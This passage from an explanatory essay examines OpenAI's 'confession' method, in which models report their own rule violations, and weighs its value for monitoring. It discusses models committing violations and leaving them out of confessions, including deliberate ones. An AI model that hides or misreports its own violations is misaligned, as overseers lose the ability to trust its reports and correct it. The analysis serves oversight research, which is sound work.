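Some published accounts of confessions treat completeness as honesty. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* suggests that items missing from a confession "can be thought of as lies". By that standard, the first model told eight lies about violations it never noticed. OpenAI writes that the model in the weak-judge experiment "only becomes more honest", and cites the share of failures it confessed as evidence. Measures of completeness and honesty may give similar results in that experiment, because a model that writes a false word count often has reason to suspect that the count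 is wrong. The results could differ widely on a task where the model can't see its own mistakes.

Confessions that miss 40% of violations can still be very useful for monitoring. A reviewer with time to check 12 of the 100 responses would find 12 violations by reading the confessed ones, but only 2.4 on average by choosing at random. A second monitor that caught half of the remaining eight would raise the total to 16. If one training task produced many confessions, developers would also know to check that task and its reward for faults. OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for this kind of diagnosis, alongside other safeguards, and stresses that they reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

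Barak and colleagues add that the most deliberate violations should be the easiest to confess, because the model knows what it did and can prove it. The violations that confessions miss would then be mostly honest mistakes. Those can still do a lot of harm, and confessions may also overlook problems that nobody thought to ask about. Developers can act on confessions, but they need another way to check responses that come without one.
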